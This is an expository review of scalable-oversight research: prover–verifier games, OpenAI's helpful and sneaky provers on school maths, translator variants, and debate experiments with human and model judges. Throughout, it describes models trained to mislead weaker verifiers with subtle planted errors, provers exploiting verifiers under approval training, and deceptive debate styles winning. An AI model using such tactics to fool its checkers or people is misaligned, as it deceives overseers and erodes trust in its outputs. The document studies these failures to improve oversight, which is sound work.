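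Training for the worst case is hard because a finite set of examples may not include the worst claim. Minimising the average error is enough if the worst error in the examples is close to the true worst error and training on the average also keeps the worst error in the examples low. Only sufficiently regular problems meet both conditions. Another option is to add a third player that looks for the true claim and the false claim on which the verifier does worst. This game has matching equilibria, but the third player must be able to produce any possible claim and know which ones are true.

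Hammond and Adam-Day also let the prover and verifier exchange several messages, and they extend the theorem to two provers with the same loss. The provers may agree on a plan beforehand but cannot communicate during the questioning, so the verifier can check their answers against each other. In complexity theory, this lets a verifier check a larger class of claims than it could with one prover.

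Other games assign the helpful and hostile roles to different provers. In the *Merlin–Arthur classifier* (Wäldchen et al., 2024), each of two provers selects part of the input, and the verifier sees one selection without knowing which prover made it. The verifier may answer "not sure", which carries no penalty when the selection came from the hostile prover. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) builds on this game, with provers called Merlin and Morgana, but it uses the theory only as motivation and its experiments do not measure the theory's quantities.

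Two further theorems concern games for language models. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) proves that verifier-leading equilibria are complete and sound when one prover argues for right answers and another for wrong ones. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, prove a similar result for a prover that rewrites another model's solution while keeping its answer. Their proof assumes that the verifier could be a perfect classifier of right and wrong solutions. A verifier that good would not need a persuasive or even a readable proof, so we can learn little from the theorem about what a weak verifier can achieve.

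### From equilibrium to training

Hammond and Adam-Day compared several of these games in two sets of experiments. In the first, small networks had to decide whether two graphs (sets of points joined by lines) had the same structure. The researchers chose the data and the verifier's design so that the verifier could not reach full accuracy alone. It learned to classify the valid cases almost perfectly when it exchanged several rounds of messages with one prover, but the one-message game and the games with two provers brought no improvement.

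They attribute this mainly to the task, which has a simple interactive solution. The verifier picks a random point in one graph and asks the prover for the matching point in the other. In the one-message game the verifier cannot ask anything, and this method is harder to learn with two provers.

The second task was to tell correct Python programs from copies into which GPT-4o-mini had inserted a subtle bug. Half of the bugs changed seven characters or fewer. GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini the verifier, and both were fine-tuned on earlier conversations for eight rounds. Every game improved on a verifier trained alone, and the two best, the many-message games with one and with two provers, did so by around 11 per cent. The researchers also had the verifier judge each test program ten times and counted the programs it got wrong every time. On this rough measure of the worst case,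 two provers with a shared loss did best.

Some of that advantage came from a weak baseline. The fine-tuning kept only conversations in which the verifier had guessed correctly, which reinforced the lone verifier's initial reluctance to accept anything. When the researchers replaced some of its guesses with the true label, the lone verifier became much more accurate on average. The same change barely affected the games' average accuracy, though it improved the worst-case results of all of them.

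These experiments did not test the central theorem, because the code verifier did not train on the worst-case loss and neither task used the more advanced methods for finding a verifier-leading equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) say in their conference slides that such equilibria are challenging to reach and that training algorithms still need much progress. In the paper, they caution that the method in its current form should not count as a guarantee of safety. Training also gives the prover practice in misleading a weaker verifier, and they worry that this skill could be used to manipulate people.

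No result here shows that training a large language model reaches the equilibrium, and coming close may not be enough. Anil and colleagues warn that a system deployed before it reaches equilibrium could behave unexpectedly. In the bit game, a verifier might reject thirteen of the ambiguous messages but accept the fourteenth 90 per cent of the time. As long as the prover never tries that message, the verifier's loss is close to zero and it does well in every test with that prover. Once a prover finds the message, the verifier accepts nine zeros in ten.

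With only sixteen messages, anyone can rule out such a gap by trying them all. A written argument of a few hundred words has too many possible versions to try, so an attack on a frozen language model can only sample them.

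## Helpful and sneaky provers on school mathematics

Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI moved the prover–verifier game from bits and small images to written mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. Their prover is a large language model that solves school word problems, and their verifier is a much smaller one that scores the solutions. The prover earns reward for convincing solutions that are correct when it plays the *helpful* role and wrong when it plays the *sneaky* role.

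The researchers wanted to improve *legibility*, meaning how easily a limited verifier can tell whether a solution is right. They cared about legibility to people, but people are too slow and expensive to judge every solution during training, so they used the small model instead and tested the results on people afterwards.

### Training on correct answers alone

The researchers used GSM, a collection of school word problems with numerical answers, and added 100,000 similar problems generated by ChatGPT. Every problem had a reference answer, so a program could label a solution correct or incorrect by comparing its last line with that answer.

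They first trained a prover on this label alone, with no verifier, so a persuasive wrong answer received no reward. The prover became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, they were largely unintelligible even when the final answer was right.

Contractors given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on. OpenAI's own summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not solve reliably. The labelling program checked only the final answer, so the reward did not favour working that a reader could follow.

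### One round of the game

The game adds the verifier back. The researchers split the training problems into two halves, one for the prover and one for the verifier, and then repeated the same round several times:

1. They take a fresh copy of the small verifier and train it on labelled solutions, half of them right and half wrong. In the first round, called round 0, all the solutions come from the untrained prover. In later rounds, some come from the provers of earlier rounds.
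2. They freeze the verifier, take a fresh copy of the prover and train it by reinforcement learning. For each problem, the prompt assigns the helpful or the sneaky role with equal probability. The sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer.
3. In the main run, they stop when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high, on average, as the helpful prover's right ones.
4. They add the new provers' solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round.

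Neither model keeps anything from one round to the next. Only the verifier's data change, so a wrong solution that convinced the verifier in round 1 appears in its round 2 data, labelled as wrong.

The verifier learns by comparison. If a right solution to a problem scores V₁ and a wrong solution to the same problem scores V₂, the loss is

−log σ(V₁ − V₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability that the first solution is right. If the right solution leads by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.13. If it trails by 2, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. A small extra penalty keeps the scores close to zero. This verifier ranks solutions and has no threshold for accepting them, so the researchers could not report a false-positive rate. They instead asked how much training a prover needs before its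 wrong solutions score like right ones.

### Two conditions on the reward

The theory behind the game uses a verifier whose score v lies between 0 and 1. Let q be 1 if a solution fits the prover's role (right for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one) and 0 if it does not. The prover's reward r(v, q) must meet two conditions:

- Any solution that fits the role earns more than any solution that does not, whatever their scores: r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all v₁ and v₂.
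- Of two solutions that fit the role, the one with the higher score earns more: r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂.

Completeness here means that for every problem, the helpful prover gives a correct solution and the verifier scores it 1. Soundness means that the verifier scores every wrong solution 0, whichever prover in the class wrote it. Theorem 1 of the paper proves that both properties hold if and only if the verifier and the two provers are at an equilibrium of the game in which the verifier commits first.

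Suppose both properties hold. The helpful prover earns r(1, 1), the highest possible reward. The sneaky prover earns r(0, 1) and cannot do better, because every wrong solution scores 0 and the first condition makes every right solution worth less to it. The verifier makes no mistakes, so it cannot do better either, and no player gains by changing strategy.

Suppose instead that the players are at an equilibrium and the verifier's loss is zero. If the helpful prover solved a problem incorrectly, switching to a correct solution would raise its reward, by the first condition. If it solved the problem correctly but scored below 1, the verifier's loss would not be zero. If any incorrect solution scored above 0, the sneaky prover could raise its reward by writing it. Each case contradicts an assumption, so both properties hold.

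The theorem takes the prover class to be all fixed rules that assign one solution to each problem, and it assumes every problem has at least one right and one wrong solution. Actual language models choose their words partly at random and can follow only some of these rules. Like Kim and Lee's proof, this one relies on a verifier that can avoid every mistake, but a model a thousand times smaller than the prover may be unable to do that.

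### Three rewards on four solutions

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards in practice. Let V be the verifier's score and V′ be that score minus the average score for the prover's batch of solutions to the same problem.

- *Signed relative convincingness* gives −1 to any solution that scores at or below the average. Above the average, it gives V′ if the solution fits the role and −V′ if it does not.
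- *Correctness-gated convincingness* gives V if the solution fits the role and −2 if it does not.
- The third reward is the verifier's score alone, V, with no roles.

In one of the study's problems, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. Suppose the prover writes four solutions with the illustrative scores below, which average 0.5.

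| Solution | Answer | V | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear steps | 45 (right) | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| B: rambling steps | 45 (right) | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| C: clear steps with one slip | 36 (wrong) | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| D: obvious nonsense | 385 (wrong) | −1.0 | −1.5 |

If the prover had written these same four solutions in each role, the rewards would be:

| Solution | Signed, helpful | Signed, sneaky | Gated, helpful | Gated, sneaky | Score alone |
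|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | −1.1 | 1.6 | −2 | 1.6 |
| B | −1 | −1 | 0.2 | −2 | 0.2 |
| C | −0.7 | 0.7 | −2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The gated reward uses the correctness label for every solution and meets both conditions of the theorem. The score alone uses no label and breaks the first condition, since the wrong solution C earns more than the correct but rambling B. The signed reward uses the label only for solutions with above-average scores. It also breaks the first condition, because the helpful prover loses more for B than for C. The researchers chose this ordering to put convincingness ahead of correctness, and it gave them their best results.

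The gated reward follows the theory most closely but trained worse. The sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong answers and only slowly learned to make them convincing. It needed fewer steps to match the helpful prover's scores in round 3 than in round 1, although it should have needed more if the verifier was getting harder to fool. A possible reason, based on the table, is that moving from the right solution A to the nonsense D gains the sneaky prover a full point under the gated reward, compared with only 0.1 under the signed reward. This makes writing any wrong answer an easy first step under the gated reward.

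Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles then settle into different styles. Most helpful solutions are right and most sneaky ones are wrong, so the verifier can do well on its training data by recognising the style, without learning anything about mathematics. To test this, they trained a very small classifier to guess which role had written a solution. With the signed reward, its accuracy was almost perfect at the end of the first round but close to chance throughout the last. With the gated reward, it could easily tell the two roles apart throughout. They add that they may not have tuned the gated version well, since they had adjusted the mixture of training data for the signed one.

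### How hard the verifier was to fool

In the main runs, which used the signed reward, the sneaky prover needed more training steps with each round to make its wrong solutions convincing. But the two roles share one set of weights, which might have slowed the sneaky role for reasons unrelated to the verifier. The researchers therefore froze the verifier from each of five rounds and trained new provers only to attack it, using each of the three rewards in turn. An attack with the signed or gated reward counted as successful when 95 per cent of the prover's solutions were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones from the same round. An attack with the score alone counted as successful when fewer than 20 per cent of the solutions were right.

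Verifiers from later rounds generally took more steps to fool, as did larger ones. After round 0, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute (the computation used in a model's initial training). A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute could still be fooled until round 4, both by attacks using the signed reward and by attacks using the score alone.

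The game worked only within a range of verifier sizes.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Outcome over the rounds |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers, poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Broadly the same pattern as in the main run |
| Equal | Accurate provers with poor legibility, and a verifier that grew no more robust |

With the smallest verifier, one solution to the problem about Shawna's father fills a paragraph with repeated promises to define useful concepts, then concludes that he paid 385 dollars. A model that small may be unable to check the work. At the other extreme, a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. The researchers offer both explanations tentatively, because poor settings could also have caused the failures.

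They also measured *best-of-n accuracy*. For each problem they took n solutions by the helpful prover, half right and half wrong, and checked whether the one the verifier scored highest was right. With two solutions, this tests whether the verifier scores the right one higher. With hundreds, one wrong solution with a very high score is enough to make the verifier fail, so a large n tests for the rare errors that training on approval would find. Best-of-n accuracy rose over the rounds, but they tested each round's verifier on solutions from the same round's prover, so part of the rise may come from solutions becoming easier to judge.

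### Subtler mistakes

The sneaky solutions that fooled the early verifiers were often absurd. In one problem, a seller has 120 glasses of lemonade and sells 60 per cent of them, and the task is to find how many are left. A high-scoring solution from early in round 1 discusses the meaning of the word "lemonade" and who the seller's relatives might be, but never calculates the answer, 48.

By round 3, many of the mistakes were small. In one problem, two flatmates want to paint 1,150 square feet, and a 50-dollar gallon of paint covers 400. The sneaky solution adds up the rooms correctly but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. The later steps follow correctly from that error, so the answer is four gallons instead of three, and 100 dollars per flatmate instead of 75.

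OpenAI shows a similar change on the problem about Shawna's father. In round 1, the sneaky prover works out correctly that Shawna is 9 and then writes that five times 9 is 36. In round 3, all its multiplication is right, but it multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. A reader has to compare the working with the question to notice the error.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 to rate small portions of each sneaky solution. Over the rounds, the average rating rose while the rating of the worst portion stayed very low, which fits a solution with one bad step among good ones. GPT-4, a stronger verifier, could still find the flaws that the small verifier missed.

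### What contractors could check in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues report two sets of human data, treating one as their main study and the other as a pilot with design flaws.

| | Main study | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 75 | 10 |
| Time per solution | 45 seconds | 1 minute |
| Order | Random assignment of solutions | Earlier rounds first, over about a month |
| Solutions judged | Starting model, prover trained on correctness alone, helpful prover | Sneaky prover, provers trained on the score alone, helpful prover trained with an equal-sized verifier |

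In the main study, contractors saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions and had to judge the whole solution without a calculator or scratch paper. They worked for at most four hours, earned the same whether or not they judged correctly, and never learned which judgements were right. The researchers dropped four people who did no better than chance and analysed 15,983 judgements.

Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly with each round of training. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and it solved far more problems. It still solved fewer than the prover trained on correctness alone. According to OpenAI's summary, the game achieved half of that prover's improvement. Kim and Lee give final accuracies of 60 per cent for the helpful prover and 80 per cent for the prover trained on correctness alone. Kirchner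 and colleagues call the shortfall a *legibility tax*.

The main study is good evidence that solutions a small model can check are also easier for hurried people to check, at least on these problems. One weakness is that it left out problems on which all 128 attempts were right or all were wrong, about a third of the problems in each round. Different provers fail on different problems, so the rounds being compared probably cover somewhat different problems.

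The paper's abstract also claims that people became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on, but only the pilot supports this. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or boredom could also have caused the decline. If practice instead made them better at spotting mistakes, the true decline would be larger than the measured one.

### Training on the score alone

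The runs that rewarded the prover with the verifier's score alone most closely resemble ordinary training on approval. In each round, the prover's accuracy eventually collapsed as it learned to exploit the verifier. The researchers stopped the round when fewer than 20 per cent of the prover's solutions were right, then added labelled solutions from the whole round to the next verifier's training data. The correctness labels could therefore influence the prover only through the verifier.

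The verifiers became harder to fool. In later rounds the collapse generally took longer to appear, although one verifier size got worse for a time. Among verifiers with up to a hundredth of the prover's compute, larger ones needed fewer rounds before the prover could no longer break them within 8,000 steps. Best-of-n accuracy also rose. But these verifiers were not reliably more robust when the researchers attacked them with the signed and gated rewards.

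Contractors judged solutions from three of these rounds and were no more accurate on the last than on the first. A verifier can thus become more robust without any detectable benefit to people. This evidence is weak because it comes from the ten contractors in the pilot, and tiredness could have hidden an improvement. Kirchner and colleagues conclude only that they lack evidence that this training makes solutions more legible to people.

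### Labels, easy problems and untried attacks

The method needs correctness labels to train the verifier in every round and to compute the prover's signed and gated rewards. A developer with that many labels could reward correct answers directly, as the baseline did, and get a more accurate model. The game instead trains the model to show working that someone can check when the answer isn't known. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on labelled problems will carry over to subjects without labels, but they trained on a single collection of problems and did not test this.

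That collection is also easy, and its solutions are short and fairly standardised. Research on harder material has found mixed evidence on whether small models can check the work of large ones. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 *reasoning traces*, the working that a model writes before it answers, from 12 open models. They gave growing portions of each trace to two much weaker models and recorded how often the weaker models reached the right answer.

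Traces from more accurate models were slightly less useful to weaker models (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the twelve models but ranked eleventh for usefulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness, so a capable model can still write traces that weaker models can follow. Among correct answers, two reward models' scores were almost unrelated to usefulness, so training on those scores would do little to encourage legible working.

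The researchers then had small models judge whether traces were correct. On competition mathematics, these checkers were less likely to reject correct traces if they came from models that had scored well on usefulness. On graduate-level science questions, this link disappeared after the researchers controlled for trace length. They attribute the difference to missing knowledge. A small model can redo a calculation, but it cannot work out a scientific fact it never learned when the argument assumes that fact. None of the twelve models had been trained to be legible to a smaller one, and no people took part, so these results are better evidence of where a small verifier is likely to fail than of what the game would achieve there.

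The evidence for soundness is limited to the attacks the researchers tried, all of which used reinforcement learning with similar rewards. They say that their attacks are far from complete and that there is no simple way to test a verifier against every prover in the same family. If an attack needs more steps to succeed, that shows only that the verifier is harder to fool.

Other tests of language-model verifiers share this limit. Zhang and colleagues gave a prover the right answers to graduate-level science questions and told it to defend a wrong one. A smaller verifier that was not told about this instruction accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. When the prover was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that its defence had to stay convincing, the number was 18. The researchers caution that they cannot estimate the chance of error against every prover from tests of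 two strategies, and neither prover had been trained against the verifier.

Hammond and Adam-Day note that the OpenAI method trains only the one-message game, and Kirchner and colleagues list longer exchanges as future work.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

The 2024 prover had to find the answer and make its solution easy to check in the same text. Its designers suspected that this caused some of the legibility tax. They suggested letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to turn the first model's working into a readable proof. Kim and Lee built such a system in 2026 with much smaller open models.

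The *solver* was a Llama-2-7B model trained on correct answers alone and then frozen. A second copy of Llama-2-7B, the *translator*, learned to rewrite the solver's working as a clear solution. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. In its sneaky role, it also receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier was Qwen2-1.5B, and training again alternated between verifier and translator over several rounds.

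Their reward resembles the signed one. A faithful translation that scores above average earns its score if the solver was right and loses it if the solver was wrong. The correctness label still affects the reward, even though the translator cannot change the answer. In their theorem, by contrast, the faithful translator earns more for being convincing even when the solver's answer is wrong.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
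|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One prover playing the 2024 game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so the system lost almost no accuracy. This result is not very impressive, because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The 22.3 per cent comes from Kim and Lee's own version of the 2024 game, which used different models, a different verifier loss and a different learning algorithm. They also acknowledge that their single prover had no space to reason before writing its proof, and that this might explain much of its shortfall.

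Legibility of the translations is harder to assess, and Kim and Lee ran no human study. They report that faithful translations became shorter and better organised over the rounds, and they give some examples. In one problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, so the total is 42 + 126 = 168. The faithful translation from round 8 works out 42 and 126, then gives the answer 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation from the same round has the same two steps but gives the answer 126.

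The two solutions differ mainly in the last line, and neither includes the addition that would show which is right. A verifier has to do the addition itself to judge the pair correctly. The correctness label depends only on the final answer, so it cannot discourage leaving this step out. This is a single example, but the translation from round 0 was wordier and did include the addition.

### What completeness should require

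Kim and Lee also object to the 2024 definition of completeness, which requires the prover's solution to every problem to be both correct and accepted. They argue that this mixes the prover's accuracy with the checkability of its proofs, since a model can fail some problems and still give proofs that anyone can check for the rest. Their definition requires only that the verifier accept the prover's solution whenever it is correct.

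Suppose a model solves 57 of 100 problems, and the verifier accepts those 57 solutions and would reject any wrong solution to any of the 100. This pair is incomplete under the 2024 definition, because the model fails on the other 43 problems, but complete and sound under Kim and Lee's. Their definition seems fairer to a model whose right answers can all be checked.

But their definition can also be met trivially. If a model fails all 100 problems and the verifier rejects everything, the pair is again complete and sound, because there is no correct solution to reject. This can happen even at an equilibrium of their game if the solver is always wrong. Meeting the definition therefore means little without the solver's accuracy, which their results include.

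The classical definition avoids both problems because it requires only that *some* prover could get every correct claim accepted. The appendix to the 2024 paper defines completeness this way, although the main text applies it to the particular prover. Under the classical definition, the model with 57 right answers can't show whether the verifier is complete, because that depends on whether a better prover could also get the correct answers to the other 43 problems accepted. Neither team tested its final verifier with a prover that could solve all the problems.

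## Debate: two advocates before one judge

Training with helpful and sneaky provers requires a correctness label for every training problem. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method for questions that have no labels because they are too hard for people to judge directly. A second model argues against the first in front of the same judge, and training rewards each model only for winning, so the reward still depends entirely on persuading the judge.

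### The game and its central claim

Two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. After training, the developer can use an opening answer without running the debate.

The debate proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that might hold for some judges and questions and fail for others.

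According to the approval formula, an opponent strengthens the reward for accuracy only if it makes the judge reject more of the wrong answers without rejecting as many more of the right ones. An opponent that always argues against the first model's answer gains from lowering both *a* and *b*, the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts. Suppose that without an opponent *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.6, so a percentage point of extra accuracy raises the first model's approval by *a* − *b* = 0.2 points. If the opponent's objections bring *a* down to 0.7 and *b* down to 0.2, the same improvement raises approval by 0.5 points. If the objections work equally well against right and wrong answers, *a* and *b* might fall to 0.6 and 0.4. The judge then accepts fewer answers of both kinds, but the reward for accuracy is still 0.2 points.

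The rules do not force either model to defend a falsehood, since both may give the same answer. Irving and colleagues hope that the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Most experiments since have assigned one side the wrong answer to see how often it wins.

### What a limited judge could settle

The theoretical support for debate is an analogy with complexity theory, in which the judge is a fast but limited program. Alone, the program can answer only questions it can solve quickly. With one prover, it can also settle claims that have short proofs, the class NP. With two opposing players and enough turns, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

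Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes between 1 and 16, when there are 6. Bob disputes the total, so Alice must give counts for each half of the range that add up to 7. Bob picks the half he says is wrong, and Alice must split it the same way.

| Range in dispute | True number of primes | Alice's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 6 | 7 |
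| 9 to 16 | 2 | 3 |
| 13 to 16 | 1 | 2 |
| 15 to 16 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 alone | 0 | 1 |

The judge only has to add a few pairs of numbers and check that 15 is 3 × 5. A dispute over a range of a million numbers would take about twenty splits. Alice can choose which half contains her error, but at least one half must contain it. If her first count had been right, she could have answered truthfully at every step, and Bob would have had no error to find.

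The judge depends on Bob to find the error, and if he picks the wrong half, the false count survives. Unlike classical soundness, this guarantee requires a competent opponent. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) expresses this as a game in which one player's payoff is the probability that the verifier accepts and the other's is the probability that it rejects. If a valid debate protocol exists for the question, the player arguing for the correct answer can secure the larger expected payoff, even with limited computing time.

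A human judge may not behave like the program in this theory. Irving and colleagues worry in particular about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes.

### Evidence that neither side can forge

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small network that had learned to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 48.2 per cent with four. In the debate, two players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The honest player won 88.9 per cent of the time with six pixels and 85.2 per cent with four.

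The players were search programs that could query the frozen judge without limit, so the dishonest one was a fairly strong attacker. The dishonest player had to announce its wrong digit in advance. When it could win with any wrong digit, the honest player's success rate fell to 74.4 and 59.7 per cent.

A player could choose misleading pixels but could not change them. Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if the material the players reveal cannot be a lie, and that debating a coin toss is useless if the coin stays hidden. The kind of evidence available also matters. Players could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest player could not point to a blank space where an 8 would have had a line. Many of the successful lies claimed that a digit was an 8 or a 9.

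### One reading question, judged two ways

Researchers measure what the opponent adds by comparing debate with *consultancy*, a baseline that Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In consultancy, a single advocate argues for an answer assigned by the researchers, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask the advocate questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues describe this as a worst-case version of training on human feedback. Zhang and colleagues note that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the judge's position.

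Suppose a judge has to decide why Mara, an engineer in a long story that the judge cannot read, switches off a landing beacon. Answer A is that the landing pad is unsafe, and answer B is that Mara is hiding stolen ore from inspectors. The story supports A.

In a consultancy for answer B, the consultant quotes Mara saying "Nobody must land here today" and says that she is afraid of the inspectors. The judge asks whether the story mentions any danger at the pad. The consultant replies that it mentions only old damage, long since repaired. The quotation is real, the explanation is plausible, and the judge cannot look for the passage that contradicts it.

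In a debate, the advocate for A can quote another line: "The pad had split in the night, and the supply ship was due at noon." If the advocate for B replies that Mara invented the crack as a cover story, the advocate for A can quote the scene where Mara finds it while alone. The judge still has not read the story, but she has seen the evidence against B.

In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, and in later ones, a program compares each quotation with the story and marks it as verified only if the words match. This check is sound and complete for the claim that the words appear in the story, however skilled the advocate is. But it does not check what the words mean or what the advocate has left out. "Nobody must land here today" passes the check whichever answer it supports, and the judge usually needs an opponent to find the quotations that the advocate omitted.

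### Experiments on reading questions

Michael and colleagues used difficult questions from QuALITY, the collection that Wen and colleagues later used to study training on human approval. Nineteen people, 12 of them from a university debate team, served as debaters and judges. Judges rated how likely each answer was to be correct, could end the session at any time, and lost a small part of their score for each extra round.

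Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models and used both people and models as judges. Each transcript had three rounds and at most 900 words, so a consultant could write 300 words per round and each debater 150. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer from two options.

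| Advocates and judges | No advocate | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human advocates, human judges | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 advocates, human judges | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues: model advocates, model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues: model advocates, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The ten-point advantage with human advocates was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The conditions were also not perfectly matched, because the researchers added consultancy several months after they began collecting debates.

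Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer convinced the judge 40 per cent of the time. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of the consultant. GPT-4 misled judges less often than people did. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74 per cent when it argued for the right one. This left little room for an opponent to improve the judge's accuracy, and GPT-4 was also worse than people at rebutting arguments and finding useful quotations.

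Quotations were checked in both set-ups, so the checks cannot explain why debate did better than consultancy. The amount of evidence cannot explain it either, because in the study with human advocates, consultants revealed 5.8 per cent of the story on average, while debaters revealed only 3.5 per cent, in fewer rounds. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim gains credibility when an opponent had a chance to refute it and did not.

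The figures from Khan and colleagues also show roughly how much the judge gains from an informed advocate and how much the opponent adds. Human judges gained 18 points from a single consultant and another 10 from a debate, while model judges gained only 6 from a consultant and another 22 from a debate. The comparison does not show how much verified quotations contributed. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence, because otherwise a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge could not detect it.

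### Selecting for persuasion

Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of making debaters and consultants more persuasive without retraining the models. A model wrote up to sixteen versions of each argument, and another model without access to the story picked the one most likely to convince the judge. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

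The researchers gave each debater one skill rating for arguing correct answers, E_C, and another for arguing wrong ones, E_I. These are Elo ratings, as in chess. When two copies of the same model debate, the chance that the correct side wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_I − E_C)/400))

Judge accuracy therefore depends only on the difference between the two ratings. A lead of 100 points for the correct side gives 64 per cent accuracy and a lead of 200 gives 76 per cent. Raising both ratings by 300 points through selection would make the debates more eloquent but the judge no more accurate. Encouragingly, the correct side's lead grew as the debaters improved. In consultancy, selection helped advocates for wrong answers more than advocates for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that this happened because the models' training had already made them good at arguing for the truth and left them more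 room to improve at arguing for falsehoods.

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) wrote 35 debating instructions in seven styles, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. For 20 generations they held tournaments on reading comprehension questions, discarded the weaker half of the instructions and had a language model write variations on the rest. In one version they selected instructions that won debates, and in another they selected pairs that together led the judge to the right answer.

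Selecting for persuasion gave test accuracy at least as good as selecting for truth, and the gap between training and test accuracy was up to 13.94 per cent smaller. In one run, an instruction's rating correlated strongly (0.892) with judge accuracy on new questions. But that run used only ten questions, and the population included a family of instructions that the researchers deliberately kept bad, which probably strengthened the correlation.

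In an example run with 100 questions, rational argument was the most successful style until deception overtook it in the final two generations. This is compatible with the high test accuracy, because a deceptive style can win debates on either side. The late change is still a reason to be cautious about extrapolating, since 20 generations may be too few to show where selection would lead.

Debate experiments on questions with a right answer test whether falsehoods are hard to defend, but a model assigned a false answer may believe it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore used 145 moral and controversial questions on which each model gave a stable opinion when the question was repeated or reworded. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own opinion. This seems to support the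 central claim of debate, because lying ordinarily means arguing against what one believes.

The support is weak, however. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question about 78 to 86 per cent of the time across debates and consultancies, so its own opinion seems to have mattered a great deal. The debaters may have done better with their own opinions partly because the judge shared them. These questions have no correct answers, so the study could not measure accuracy. A separate model rated the arguments *against* the debaters' opinions as clearer and more relevant, and when debaters spoke in turn the judge favoured the second speaker. Quality of argument, speaking order and agreement with the judge can therefore all influence the result independently of the truth.

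### When the judge already knows something

In the reading experiments, the judge could not see the story, so almost anything true that an advocate revealed was new to her. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested several kinds of task with language models as judges. Debate did better than consultancy on all of them when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. Debate also did better than the judge answering alone on reading tasks with a hidden text, but the results were mixed on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

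These researchers also let the advocates choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use a model. Debate still convinced judges of wrong answers less often than consultancy did. Consultancy is a weaker baseline than the judge answering alone, because a single advocate for a wrong answer can make the judge less accurate than having no advocate.

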